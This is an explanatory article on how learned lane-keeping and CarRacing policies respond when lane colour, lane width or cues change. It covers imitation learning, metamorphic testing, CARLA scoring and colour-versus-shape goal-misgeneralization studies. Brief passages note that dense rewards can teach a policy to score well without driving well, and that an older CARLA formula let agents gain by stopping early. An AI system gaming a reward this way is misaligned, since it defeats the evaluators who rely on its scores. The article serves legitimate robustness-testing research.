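# Testing learned lane-keeping policies with changed lane colour and lane width

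## Learned lane keeping and what counts as an infraction

Lane keeping means keeping a vehicle inside its lane. Some systems only warn the driver when the car drifts over a line, and others steer the car. In a learned lane-keeping system, a neural network turns images from a front camera into steering commands, without hand-written rules about lane lines. The learned function from observations to steering and speed is called a policy, and a policy together with the vehicle it drives is called an agent.

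Nobody wrote the policy's steering rule, so nobody can look up which features of the road it depends on. One way to find out is to repaint the white lines yellow or move them closer together, send the agent down the same route again, and count how often it leaves the lane. Each lane departure is an infraction, as is a crash or any other recorded breach of driving rules. Infractions are easy to count in a simulator, but interpreting the count is harder because it depends on how the policy learned to steer and what a good driver would have done on the changed road.

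### How a policy learns to steer

The usual method is imitation, also known as behaviour cloning. Engineers record what a driver saw and how the driver steered, then adjust the network until its steering matches. Innocenti, Lindén and colleagues (2017), in *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance*, did this with recordings from Volvo test cars on European roads. They extracted about 2.5 million pairs of a grayscale image and a steering angle. Straight driving swamped the bends, so they discarded part of it and kept about 1.4 million pairs. Training then made the mean squared error as small as possible:

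(1/N) Σ (aᵢ − π(sᵢ))²

Here sᵢ is an image, aᵢ is the human driver's steering for that image, π(sᵢ) is the policy's steering and N is the number of pairs. The formula contains no term for lane lines. If the edge of the grass predicts the driver's steering as well as the painted line does, a policy that follows the grass reaches the same error as one that follows the line.

A policy that takes grayscale camera images as input can register a new lane colour only as a change in brightness. A yellow line as bright as the white one it replaced would leave that input almost unchanged. Testers should therefore check whether the camera provides colour or grayscale images before interpreting the results of a colour test.

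Lane-keeping policies can learn from recordings of an autopilot instead of a human driver. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) collected training data in simulators from an autopilot that had the exact road geometry and the car's position, then trained three camera-based steering networks to copy it.

Reinforcement learning does not need a driver to imitate. The policy acts in a simulator and receives a numerical reward after each action, and training shifts it towards actions that bring in more reward. For lane following, the designer has to choose what to reward. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) compared dense rewards, which the simulator computes at every step from quantities such as the distance to the lane centre, with sparse rewards for finishing the route without a collision or serious infraction. Dense rewards make learning faster,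 but they can also teach the policy to score well on the formula without driving well. In this study, the first policy learned from dense rewards. A second policy reused only the first one's internal model of how the scene develops and then learned from sparse rewards. The second policy succeeded about 23% more often, in relative terms, on lane-following routes that neither had met in training. Both policies worked from a bird's-eye picture that the simulator had already sorted into classes such as road and vehicle, so a change in lane colour should not affect them.

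### Why small errors build up

A network can match recorded steering closely and still drive badly. Biagiola and colleagues tested their networks offline, by measuring the accuracy of single predictions on labelled images, and online, by checking whether the network could keep a simulated car in its lane along several hundred generated roads. The online test is closed-loop, meaning that the policy's actions determine what it sees next.

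A car travelling at 20 metres per second with its heading half a degree off the direction of the lane drifts sideways by about 17 centimetres every second, or nearly 90 centimetres in five seconds. This changes the camera view, and because human drivers seldom let a car drift that far, the recordings hold few examples of steering back. The policy has to correct its mistake using the kind of image it was trained on least, so a second mistake is more likely than the first.

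This tends to happen, but not always. Innocenti and colleagues turned the simulated steering wheel mid-drive to push the car out of line. They report that their policy recovered, and they attribute this to the variety in their recordings. Distance also matters, and *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) pairs short traffic scenarios with long routes because the long routes expose accumulated error.

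A policy trained by imitation can also stop and never start again, because in the training data a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next frame. Chitta, Prakash and colleagues (2022), in *TransFuser*, call this the inertia problem. They addressed it with a hand-written rule that makes the car creep forward at 4 metres per second for a second and a half after 55 seconds without movement. Without such a rule, an agent that stopped at the first yellow line and stayed there would finish the test with no recorded lane crossings.

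Single images are therefore a poor guide to infraction counts. Yellow paint may shift the steering by an amount that looks harmless in any one frame and still put the car on the grass a hundred metres later. A large steering error in one frame can also cause no infraction if the policy corrects itself over the next few frames.

### Changing the paint and changing the lane

Suppose a policy has trained only on lanes 3.75 metres wide with white lines. A test under the same conditions is in-distribution, while a test with yellow lines is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it differs from training in at least one known way. A factor is a property that the tester changes, such as line colour, and its levels are the values it takes, such as white and yellow. Lane width is another factor, with levels of 3.75 and 3.0 metres in this example. A setup is any combination of levels, such as yellow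 lines on a 3.0 metre lane.

To learn how the yellow paint affected the policy in that last setup, the tester needs a control, in which the factor under test keeps its training value and everything else stays the same. The control for colour is white lines on a 3.0 metre lane, and the control for width is yellow lines on a 3.75 metre lane. No published study appears to have tested learned policies on all four combinations and counted infractions, so the evidence has to come from studies that changed one of these factors or a similar one.

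Colour and width are different kinds of change. New paint leaves the lane where it was, so the correct path normally stays the same, and any change in the driving comes from the policy. A new width alters the task. The simplest measure of this is the side margin, the free space on each side of a centred vehicle:

side margin = (lane width − vehicle width) / 2

Innocenti and colleagues simulated a car about 2 metres wide in lanes of 3.75 metres, which leaves a margin of 0.875 metres on each side. Narrowing the lane to 3.0 metres reduces its width by a fifth but cuts the margin by more than two fifths, to 0.5 metres. An agent that always swings 0.6 metres to either side of the centre therefore never crosses the lines of the wide lane but constantly crosses those of the narrow one, even though its driving is identical.

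Narrowing a lane can also move its centre. If both lanes of a two-lane road shrink towards the line between them, the centre of each lane moves 37.5 centimetres closer to that line, from 1.875 to 1.5 metres away, and a good driver moves with it. If the tester instead moves both edges of a lane inwards equally, the centre stays in place and only the margin changes. Reports of width tests should state which method the tester used.

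### Stating the expected behaviour in advance

Software testers have a tool for programs whose correct output nobody can write down beforehand. They state how the output should respond when the input changes. Such a statement is a metamorphic relation, and Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, define it for learned policies. Let P be the program and let x and y be two inputs. The relation has the form

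if rᵢ(x, y), then rₒ(P(x), P(y))

where rᵢ describes how the two inputs relate and rₒ how the two outputs must relate. For line colour, rᵢ could be "road y is road x with every white line repainted yellow", and rₒ could be "the two driven paths never lie more than 20 centimetres apart". A violation shows that the policy is wrong somewhere. A pass shows much less, since an agent that drives into the same ditch on both roads satisfies the relation perfectly. That is one more reason to look at the control setup first.

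The 20 centimetres is a judgement call. *DeepTest* (2017), an early application of the idea to steering networks, began from the strict version, in which a change of lighting or weather should leave the steering angle identical. That raises too many false alarms, because a car can safely tolerate small variations in steering. The study therefore tied the tolerance to the network's ordinary error:

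(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human's steering angle for image i, θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the altered image, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, and λ is a multiplier that the tester sets. A small λ causes false alarms, while a large one hides real faults. In closed-loop tests, the tester can likewise base the tolerance on how much the agent's path varies between repeated drives on unchanged roads.

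Changes to lane width need more care. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used an image generator to narrow the lane in camera pictures while keeping its direction, and expected the network's output to stay within a margin of error. They treated violations as crash warnings on recordings from a driving simulator. Violations under the narrowed lane flagged 135 of 196 crashes and raised 87 false alarms in 480 safe cases. Changing only the background worked about as well, with 137 crashes flagged and 77 false alarms. Instability under a narrower lane therefore helps predict failure, but apparently no more than instability under a changed background.

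Expecting nearly constant output is reasonable for single images. Over a whole drive, this expectation fails wherever the lane centre moves, because the car should then steer towards the new centre. A better relation for width is that the car's offset from the centre of its current lane should stay about the same when the lane narrows.

Some relations require the behaviour to change. Gross and colleagues give the example of a simulated spacecraft that should use more thrust when gravity increases. In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) derived relations for cars from German and Californian traffic rules. One of these relations is that a car approaching an intersection should slow down once the tester adds a red light.

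Line colour can fall into this group, because it sometimes carries legal meaning. In Germany, yellow markings are temporary and override white ones, according to the driving-test trainer ClickClickDrive. Köhler's (2017) doctoral dissertation on motorway work zones also describes yellow as the colour that shows the changed routing. If a tester lays yellow lines beside white ones on a German road, an agent that keeps following the white lines is therefore at fault. The convention is not universal, since a draft European standard, DIN's *Road marking materials*, covers temporary markings in white, yellow and orange.

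Repainting every line yellow removes the German conflict, because no white line remains to be overridden. However, the test roads of Biagiola and colleagues have white edge lines and a yellow line between the two lanes. A policy trained on them could have learned to keep the yellow line on its left, and it would lose that cue on a road where every line is yellow.

### What simulators record

The simplest infraction is crossing a lane line. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that many researchers use, detects these crossings from the road description in the map file rather than from the visible paint, according to its *Sensors reference*. If a tester moves the painted lines without changing the map file, the detector will report crossings where the lines used to be. Changing only the lines' colour doesn't cause this problem.

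CARLA's collision detector can register an event in every frame while contact continues, so one long scrape along a barrier may appear as dozens of collisions unless the tester merges the events.

Off-road driving can be measured by distance as well as by count, and Chitta and colleagues report the share of kilometres driven off-road. Biagiola and colleagues use a simpler measure, in which a drive fails when the car goes out of bounds and passes if it stays in the right-hand lane to the end. Innocenti and colleagues use a graded penalty that is zero while the car keeps well clear of the line and rises to one as its side reaches the line, so it also detects drift that never becomes a crossing.

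According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rules of its public competition, the simulator ends a route early if the agent strays more than 30 metres from it or takes no action for 180 simulated seconds. An agent that leaves the road and is stopped after 200 metres can't commit any more infractions, so raw counts need to be divided by distance or time.

The competition condenses all this into one number per route, the driving score:

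driving score = R × P, with P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

R is the percentage of the route completed, nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is the coefficient for that type. The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting another vehicle, 0.60 for hitting a static object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. Distance driven off-road does not count towards R. An agent that completes 80% of a route, hits one static object and runs one red light has P = 1 / (1 + 0.60 + 0.40) = 0.5 and a driving score of 80 × 0.5 = 40.

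Until March 2025, CARLA calculated the penalty by multiplying together a factor below 1 for every infraction. Under this formula, given in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the same drive gets a penalty of 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.455 and a score of 36.4. CARLA changed the formula because agents could gain by stopping early. The older formula is still used in the Bench2Drive benchmark, as *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes. There, the same model scores 65.89 or 73.86 depending on how the rules treat slow driving, so a driving score means little unless the version of the rules is given. Neither version of CARLA's formula penalises touching a lane line, so an agent could do so many times and still score 100. For lane-keeping tests, the separate counts matter more than the score.

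### Losing the ability to drive, and driving towards the wrong thing

Counting infractions, even carefully, does not explain why the agent left its lane. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible under the new conditions, from goal misgeneralization, in which it competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant to train. Their formal test for goal misgeneralization requires that the reward under the new conditions is low and that the agent's trajectories are more probable under a mixture of reward-seeking agents than under a mixture of policies that optimise nothing.

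Their best-known case is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent jumped over obstacles as skilfully as before, but it mostly ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

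A second experiment is more relevant to lane paint. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs. The agent usually followed colour rather than shape, although the training reward had not distinguished between them.

A cloned driving policy has no reward, so the infraction count has to stand in for low reward when the distinction is applied to driving. Suppose the same 2-metre-wide car is in a lane narrowed to 3.0 metres. One agent weaves and ends up in the verge. Another learned on wide lanes to keep 0.875 metres from the left line and still does so smoothly. This leaves only 12.5 centimetres on the right, so every slight wobble puts a wheel over the edge line. The two agents may cross the lines equally often, and the tester can distinguish them only by their paths,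 because the second keeps a steady distance from the left line. The tester can then move that line alone and see whether the car follows it.

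## Recoloured roads in the CarRacing game

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, ran an early set of colour tests on a learned driving policy, using a racing game instead of a road simulator. They trained an agent on the game's usual grey road and green grass, then changed the colours and other parts of the picture without retraining it. The agent is tiny by current standards, and its scores don't indicate how today's driving systems would perform. The experiment is still useful because the researchers could see which parts of the image the agent used to steer. The agent passed a colour test but drove onto the wrong road in another test.

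### The game and the agent

CarRacing shows a small car from above on a randomly generated closed track. The policy receives this view as a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels and controls the steering, accelerator and brake. The track is a plain grey strip with red and white markers at the turns. It has no painted lane lines, so "lane colour" here means the colour of the road surface. The documentation, Gymnasium's *Car Racing*, gives a scoring rule that amounts to

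score = 1000 × (tiles visited / N) − 0.1 × frames

where N is the number of tiles that make up the track. A car that finishes in 732 frames scores 926.8. Driving far off the track costs another 100 points and ends the episode. Tang and colleagues stopped each episode after 1,000 frames, and they counted the game as solved if an agent averaged more than 900 over 100 episodes.

This score does not count infractions such as leaving the road. A car that cuts across the grass loses only the reward for the tiles it misses. An agent that scores 500 after 1,000 frames has visited 60% of the tiles, but it may have left the road once or twenty times.

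The agent, called AttentionAgent, first cuts the image into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch becomes a row of 147 numbers, and the rows together form a matrix X. The agent then computes

A = softmax((XWₖ)(XW_q)ᵀ / √147)

The learned matrices Wₖ and W_q compress each patch from 147 numbers to four. Softmax then rescales each row of the result into positive numbers that add up to 1. The importance of patch j is the sum of column j of A, and the agent keeps the ten patches with the highest sums.

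The controller, a network with 16 memory units that outputs the driving commands, receives only the positions of those ten patches. Colour can therefore affect the driving only by changing which patches the agent selects. Ordinary gradient training cannot handle the all-or-nothing step of picking the top ten, so the researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants of the agent's 3,667 parameters and shifts towards those that score best.

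On normal tracks, the selected patches lay mostly along the left border of the road and moved to the turns before the car changed direction. Tang and colleagues attribute the preference for the left to the car always driving anticlockwise. Patches containing the red and white markers had the highest importance, while patches of open grass had almost none.

### Scores after small changes to the picture

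For the colour test, the researchers drew two random numbers between −0.2 and 0.2 at the start of each episode. They added one to the red, green and blue values of the road and the other to those of the grass. These values run from 0 to 1, so the largest change, 0.2, equals 51 of the 255 brightness steps. The average size of the change was half that. In a separate test, they put a black bar 75 pixels wide down each side of the picture, in a window 1,000 pixels wide. In another, they placed a red blob ahead of the car and to its right.

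They ran the same tests on three other agents. In the world-model agent, a network first learns to compress and reconstruct images of the game, and a controller drives from the compressed images. The GA agent uses the same architecture, but a genetic algorithm evolves all its parts together. The PPO agent learned through proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning method. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation over 100 episodes.

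| Agent | Original | Colour change | Side bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| GA | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |

AttentionAgent's score fell by about 5% after the colour change, compared with 27% for the world-model agent, 42% for PPO and 49% for GA. AttentionAgent's drop is small but probably real, since the standard error of its mean after the colour change is only about 11 points (112 / √100). PPO's 10-point drop with the blob could easily be due to chance.

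Of the three comparison agents, the world-model agent performed best with new colours and worst with the bars and the blob. Tang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to encode everything needed to redraw the picture, including details irrelevant to driving, so an unfamiliar object could corrupt the code its controller used. A good result in a colour test is therefore weak evidence that an agent will handle other visual changes.

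Scores in this game run from about −200 to a little over 900, and PPO's standard deviation of 464 is close to the largest possible for a mean of 505, so PPO probably drove almost normally with some colour pairs and failed almost completely with others. The average doesn't show which pairs those were. The comparison also uses only one trained agent per method, so it doesn't measure differences between training seeds.

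### Why the colour test was easy

Adding the same number to all three colour channels makes a surface lighter or darker without changing its hue. *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tang and Ha, 2020) describes the tracks altered this way as "brighter or darker scenery". Unless a value reaches the end of the scale, the gap between green and red stays the same in every pixel, so the grass remains greener than the road. Repainting a white line yellow is different because it mostly removes blue.

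The algebra of the agent shows how it could pass one test and fail the other. Take a patch x that lies entirely on grass, and add c to all its values. Its compressed version becomes

(x + c·1)W = xW + c·(1W)

where 1 is a row of 147 ones, so that 1W contains the column sums of W. If the weights in each column roughly cancel out, a change in brightness has almost no effect on the patch's importance. The same weights could still be strongly positive for blue and negative for green, in which case a bluer surface would change the importance a great deal. Whether AttentionAgent's weights have this pattern is unknown, but passing the brightness test doesn't rule it out.

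*The Distracting Control Suite* (2021), a benchmark built on simulated robots, uses a harder kind of change. It shifts each colour channel by a separate random amount between −β and β, where β sets the difficulty, so hue changes along with brightness.

The colour test also appears to have left AttentionAgent's strongest cue, the red and white markers, unchanged, since the researchers shifted the colours of the road and the grass. They acknowledge that their changes suited attention-based agents, and that their method might do as badly as others or worse if the objects of interest were altered, which they had not done.

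Changing the road and the grass together also makes it unclear which one caused a drop in score. Grigsby and Qi (2020), in *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, avoided this problem in tests on simulated robots by switching each kind of visual change on or off separately. They also used separate random seeds for the appearance and the robot's starting position, so they could vary the look of a scene while keeping the rest the same. Agents trained on a single appearance lost 74% to 100% of their score when everything visual changed at once.

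### A second lane, videos and noise

Tang and colleagues next drew a fake lane beside the real one, with a different value in its blue channel. The selected patches moved to the fake lane, and the car crossed over and stayed there. Training had included only one road, so an agent that followed any strip with suitable edges earned the same reward as one that kept to the correct lane. The result resembles the CoinRun case, in which the agent kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal. A count of lane departures might include only the single crossing, even though the car then drove steadily in the wrong lane for a long stretch.

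It is not clear how much the blue mattered, because the demonstration changed the number of lanes and the colour together. The researchers also gave no score or number of trials, and they did not test a fake lane in the same grey as the real one. If the car crossed to a grey fake lane as well, that would mean the agent cannot tell which lane is its own, while crossing only to the blue one would mean the colour attracts it. Another copy of the agent might behave differently, since *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that retrained agents can differ in the colour channels they rely on.

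The agent could not drive properly after larger changes to the background. When a cat video replaced the grass, the car stopped and the agent attended to the cat's white belly instead of the road. With random noise as the background, the agent selected only patches of noise and its score dropped to −58 ± 12. A car loses 100 points over the full 1,000 frames, so one that stayed within the playing field would get this score by visiting about 4% of the tiles.

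These failures suggest that the agent selects patches with strong contrast or fine detail. In the ordinary game, such patches lie mainly at the edges of the road, and their positions are a good guide to steering. A video or a field of noise has plenty of detail away from the road, so the agent would select patches that are less useful for steering, even though the road had not changed.

The researchers also trained new agents from scratch on the noisy background. These agents still selected only noise, yet the version with ten patches scored 577 ± 243. Tang and Ha think it located the road from the number of patches it selected on the left and right of the screen. The average score rose from 452 with five patches to 660 with twenty. Because such an agent finds the road by the absence of noise, it would probably pass any test that repainted the road in another plain colour. A tester who looked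 only at the score could easily conclude that it recognised roads.

### Training with random colours

CarRacing now has a built-in setting, `domain_randomize=True`, that gives the background and the track new colours at every reset. An agent trained with this setting cannot rely on the road being grey, so it has to use cues that still work when the colours change, such as the boundary between two surfaces or the colour under the car, which always starts in the middle of the road.

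For this agent, a new pair of colours from the same generator is an in-distribution test. For example, *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained one CarRacing agent on the normal colours and another on colours drawn from the entire RGB range, then compared their scores across that range. The test was OOD only for the first agent. The second had trained on the full range, so no plain colour could be an OOD test for it.

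The tester then has to change something that stayed fixed in training, or exclude a range of colours from training. For example, the road could switch colour halfway round the track, or the tester could add a fake lane in exactly the same colour as the real one. The fake lane is particularly useful because random colours alone give the agent no practice in choosing between two roads, so an agent could handle every colour in the generator and still cross into the fake lane.

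The game can also keep its current colours on reset, using `options={"randomize": False}`. A tester can then run an agent on many different tracks in one colour pair before moving on to the next. This would show which colour pairs make the agent fail, which the averages from 2020 do not show.

### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Tang and Ha released their modified tracks as a test suite called CarRacingExtension. None of the later studies described here reran the original colour test on AttentionAgent, but several changed the agent or the way they tested it.

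Pinto and Tavares (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, retrained AttentionAgent on a smaller computing budget, and it scored 889. Their own version, which scored 910, applies a learned adjustment to the image, reduces each colour channel to on or off, and groups neighbouring pixels of the same colour into regions. The controller receives the position of only one region. The evolved agent chose the smaller area of grass, which usually lies in the direction of the next turn. Pinto and Tavares report no recolouring test. Judging from their design, a small colour shift would have no effect until it pushed a channel past the on/off threshold, and then a whole region could merge with its neighbour.

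In *Optimizing Sensory Neurons*, Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) changed the calculation inside an existing layer that processes greyscale images and passes the result to AttentionAgent. They say one focus of their CarRacing experiment is generalization beyond the training conditions, but report only training speed and scores on the ordinary track. Because their agent receives no colour, the fake-lane result may not apply to it.

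In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to reuse a policy after the colours change. They used green, red and blue grass, variants that also appear in *R3L* (2024). They split each trained network into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a controller, which turns those numbers into actions. From pairs of frames showing the same scene in two colours, they calculated a simple mathematical map from one encoder's numbers to another's. A controller trained on green grass, combined with an encoder trained on red grass, scored 859 ± 41 with the map and 157 ± 248 without it.

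The low score without the map probably comes from mismatched internal codes rather than from colour. Separately trained networks use different codes even when their colours match. When the researchers joined parts from separately trained green-grass agents, the combination scored only 175 ± 304. Each encoder also processed only the grass colour it had trained on, so the experiment did not test how an agent handles a new colour. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) presents this way of recombining policies as one application of a general approach to matching the internal codes of separately trained networks.

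A better control for colour tests comes from Breakout, a game where the player knocks out bricks with a ball. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared recolouring the bricks with recolouring the score display and upper wall, keeping the number of altered pixels similar. This helps to separate the effect of recolouring something the agent uses from the effect of changing the picture at all. An equivalent test in CarRacing would compare repainting the road's edges with repainting the same number of pixels in the open grass. If AttentionAgent steers by the edges, repainting them should lower its score more than repainting the grass.

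## How colour preferences differ between retrained agents

The CarRacing comparison used one trained agent per method, so it could not show whether a retrained AttentionAgent would steer by the same colours. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek of the University of Bath studied that question with a much simpler task, training more than 1,000 agents and running them for over 10 million episodes. Each agent had to reach a yellow line in a small maze, where the line was an object to collect rather than a lane marking. Training on this task takes little enough compute to repeat hundreds of times, which nobody appears to have done with a lane-keeping policy.

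### A red line or a yellow gem

The study began with the maze experiment of Langosco and colleagues, whose agent usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. That result is weaker than it looks because the line was often missing from the agent's input. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the thin line vanished completely about half the time, and the gem about a fifth of the time.

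Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, with objects in pure colours that stay visible after shrinking. It has no dead ends, so an agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. Training one agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours.

In the test, the maze contains a red line, which has the right shape, and a yellow gem, which has the right colour. This conflict test separates two cues that always appeared together in training. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent takes about 4 steps on average and a randomly moving one about 96, so the step count shows whether the agent can still navigate.

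The preference figure also needs a baseline, because an agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. With an invisible second object in the maze, this happened in about 20% of episodes, so reaching an object first 80% of the time counts as a full preference. The first agent reached the gem first in 81% of episodes and took 4 steps on average. It had therefore kept its skill and followed colour as consistently as the test can measure.

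### One hundred copies of the same agent

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents with the same procedure, changing only the training seed, which set the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. Most strongly preferred the gem, as the first agent had, but several had no preference and were just as quick.

When the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents now preferred the line, which suggests that they followed shape, while others still preferred the gem. Agent 3016 preferred the line and agent 3472 the gem, and both were fully capable. A researcher who had trained only agent 3016 would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who had trained only agent 3472. Chance in the test can't explain this difference, because the standard error of a preference measured over 1,000 mazes is at most 1.6 percentage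 points.

With a blue line, all the agents preferred the gem, and some lost much of their ability to reach anything.

### What each colour channel contains

It is odd that a change from red to green should turn a colour preference into a shape preference. The explanation lies in how a computer stores the picture, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow has no grid of its own. On a black background, the objects have these values:

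| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

Suppose an agent has learned to find the yellow line through the green channel alone. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem, because only the gem appears in that channel. Given a choice between a green line and the gem, it goes to the line, because both appear and the line looks exactly like the training goal. The agent seems to prefer colour in the first test and shape in the second, although its rule has not changed. An agent that relies on the red channel goes to the line in the first test and the gem in the second.

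Training gives agents no reason to favour either the red or the green channel, since the yellow line is equally bright in both. A blue line is invisible in both, so the gem is the only visible object. Some agents may have got lost because the gem was the wrong shape.

This account doesn't explain why hardly any agents chose the red line in the original test, when those that rely on the red channel should have. The researchers suspected the maze's background textures, which are not equally bright in the three channels and can hide an object in one channel more than in another. They replaced the textures with plain black and trained 100 new agents. The results for the red and green lines became much more alike, consistent with this explanation. When shown a red line and a green line together, the new agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

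If the channel determines the choice, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Across the 100 agents, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). That is a strong relationship for such a simple explanation, but much of the variation remains unexplained. Agent 8894 preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well.

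In a further experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains the goal. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents should have chosen the line, because it looks the same as the goal in the red channel. But about half chose the gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain why. Some of these agents chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time, so they were apparently avoiding the other line, perhaps treating it as a wall. The green component of the yellow line might have led some of them to avoid it in the same way.

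### Rare agents

The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line on black. White is the colour closest to ordinary lane paint, and it is bright in all three colour channels, so agents can learn the task in more ways. The researchers tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and searched the results for unusual cases.

Agent 439 was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent 2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Agents 56 and 3824 had no preference between a white line and a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Agent 2505 had no colour preference at all and coped with every pair.

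With only one case in 512, the true frequency of agents like 439 could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The search also covered many measurements, so it was likely to find something odd. But the behaviour itself is real, because each preference was again measured over 1,000 mazes.

### Shape wins in another maze

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape generally influenced agents' choices between objects more than colour did. They trained 298 agents to reach objects such as red crosses and blue rings, training some of them on two goals in succession. They then offered the agents 276 pairs of objects and counted reaching neither as a separate outcome. An agent trained on a red cross mainly followed the shape, but one trained on a red diamond mainly followed the colour. Agents trained on black objects,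 which matched the maze walls, relied on shape.

The cue an agent follows depends on how well each cue stands out, so it would be wrong to say that learned agents generally prefer colour. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training sequence, so differences between agents in their study may partly reflect the random seed.

### Why a lane test needs a conflict

If a policy trained on white lines commits no more infractions when the lines are yellow, it may recognise lines of any colour. It may also be following the edge of the grass and ignoring the paint, or relying on a colour channel in which white and yellow look alike. On a grey road with a value of 100 in the red, green and blue channels, a pure white line is 155 steps brighter than the road in all three. A pure yellow line is also 155 steps brighter in red and green, but 100 steps darker in blue. Real paint is less pure,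 but the pattern is similar enough to be useful. *Real time Detection of Lane Markers in Urban Streets* (2014) describes a hand-written lane detector that used only the red channel because it showed white and yellow lines better than greyscale did.

A test that puts the cues in conflict can separate some of these explanations. If the painted lines bend left while the grass edge continues straight, an agent that follows the grass will go straight. Repainting the lines in place would not reveal this, because the lines and the grass edge would still run in the same direction.

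Research on image recognition has used conflict tests for longer, with pictures that combine, for example, the outline of a keyboard with the texture of elephant skin. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that such tests show which cue a model follows when the two disagree, but not how much its ordinary performance depends on either. To measure that dependence, the tester has to weaken one cue at a time, for instance by fading the lane lines. However, fading the lines and blurring the grass may remove different amounts of useful information, so the resulting drops in performance are not directly comparable.

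The two cues also have to be separate and equally visible. According to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), the texture in the usual conflict pictures also includes colour and pieces of outline. Kim, Lee and colleagues add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that one cue often dominates the other, as with the keyboard, whose outline is unrecognisable. Road markings have the same problem as the vanishing line in the original maze. In an image 200 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, a line 15 centimetres wide and 40 metres ahead covers only about two thirds of a pixel, while the grass beside it covers many pixels.

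Kim and colleagues also object to reporting preference as a ratio, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The maze study avoids this problem by plotting preference against steps taken. A lane test can avoid it by reporting infractions in the control setup beside the conflict result.

### Steering can compromise

A maze agent ends up at one object or the other, but a lane-keeping policy has no second goal, except in special cases such as the fake lane in CarRacing. Its steering angle can take any value, so when two cues correspond to different angles, the policy can steer at an angle between them.

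In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) ran something close to a conflict test on PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network. They first located the parts of each image that most strongly activated the network, which included lane lines, road edges and parked cars. Then they shifted those parts, the rest of the image, or the whole image sideways. Across 200 images, shifting the parts that most strongly activated the network changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the rest had a much smaller effect.

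The same method could measure the influence of the paint alone. Let s₀ be the steering on the original image, s_L the steering after only the lines move, and s_A the steering after everything moves by the same distance. The weight of the lines is then

w = (s_L − s₀) / (s_A − s₀)

A weight of 1 means the lines account for the whole response, and 0 means moving them has no effect. Bojarski and colleagues did not calculate this weight for lane lines, because they moved the lines together with the other important parts.

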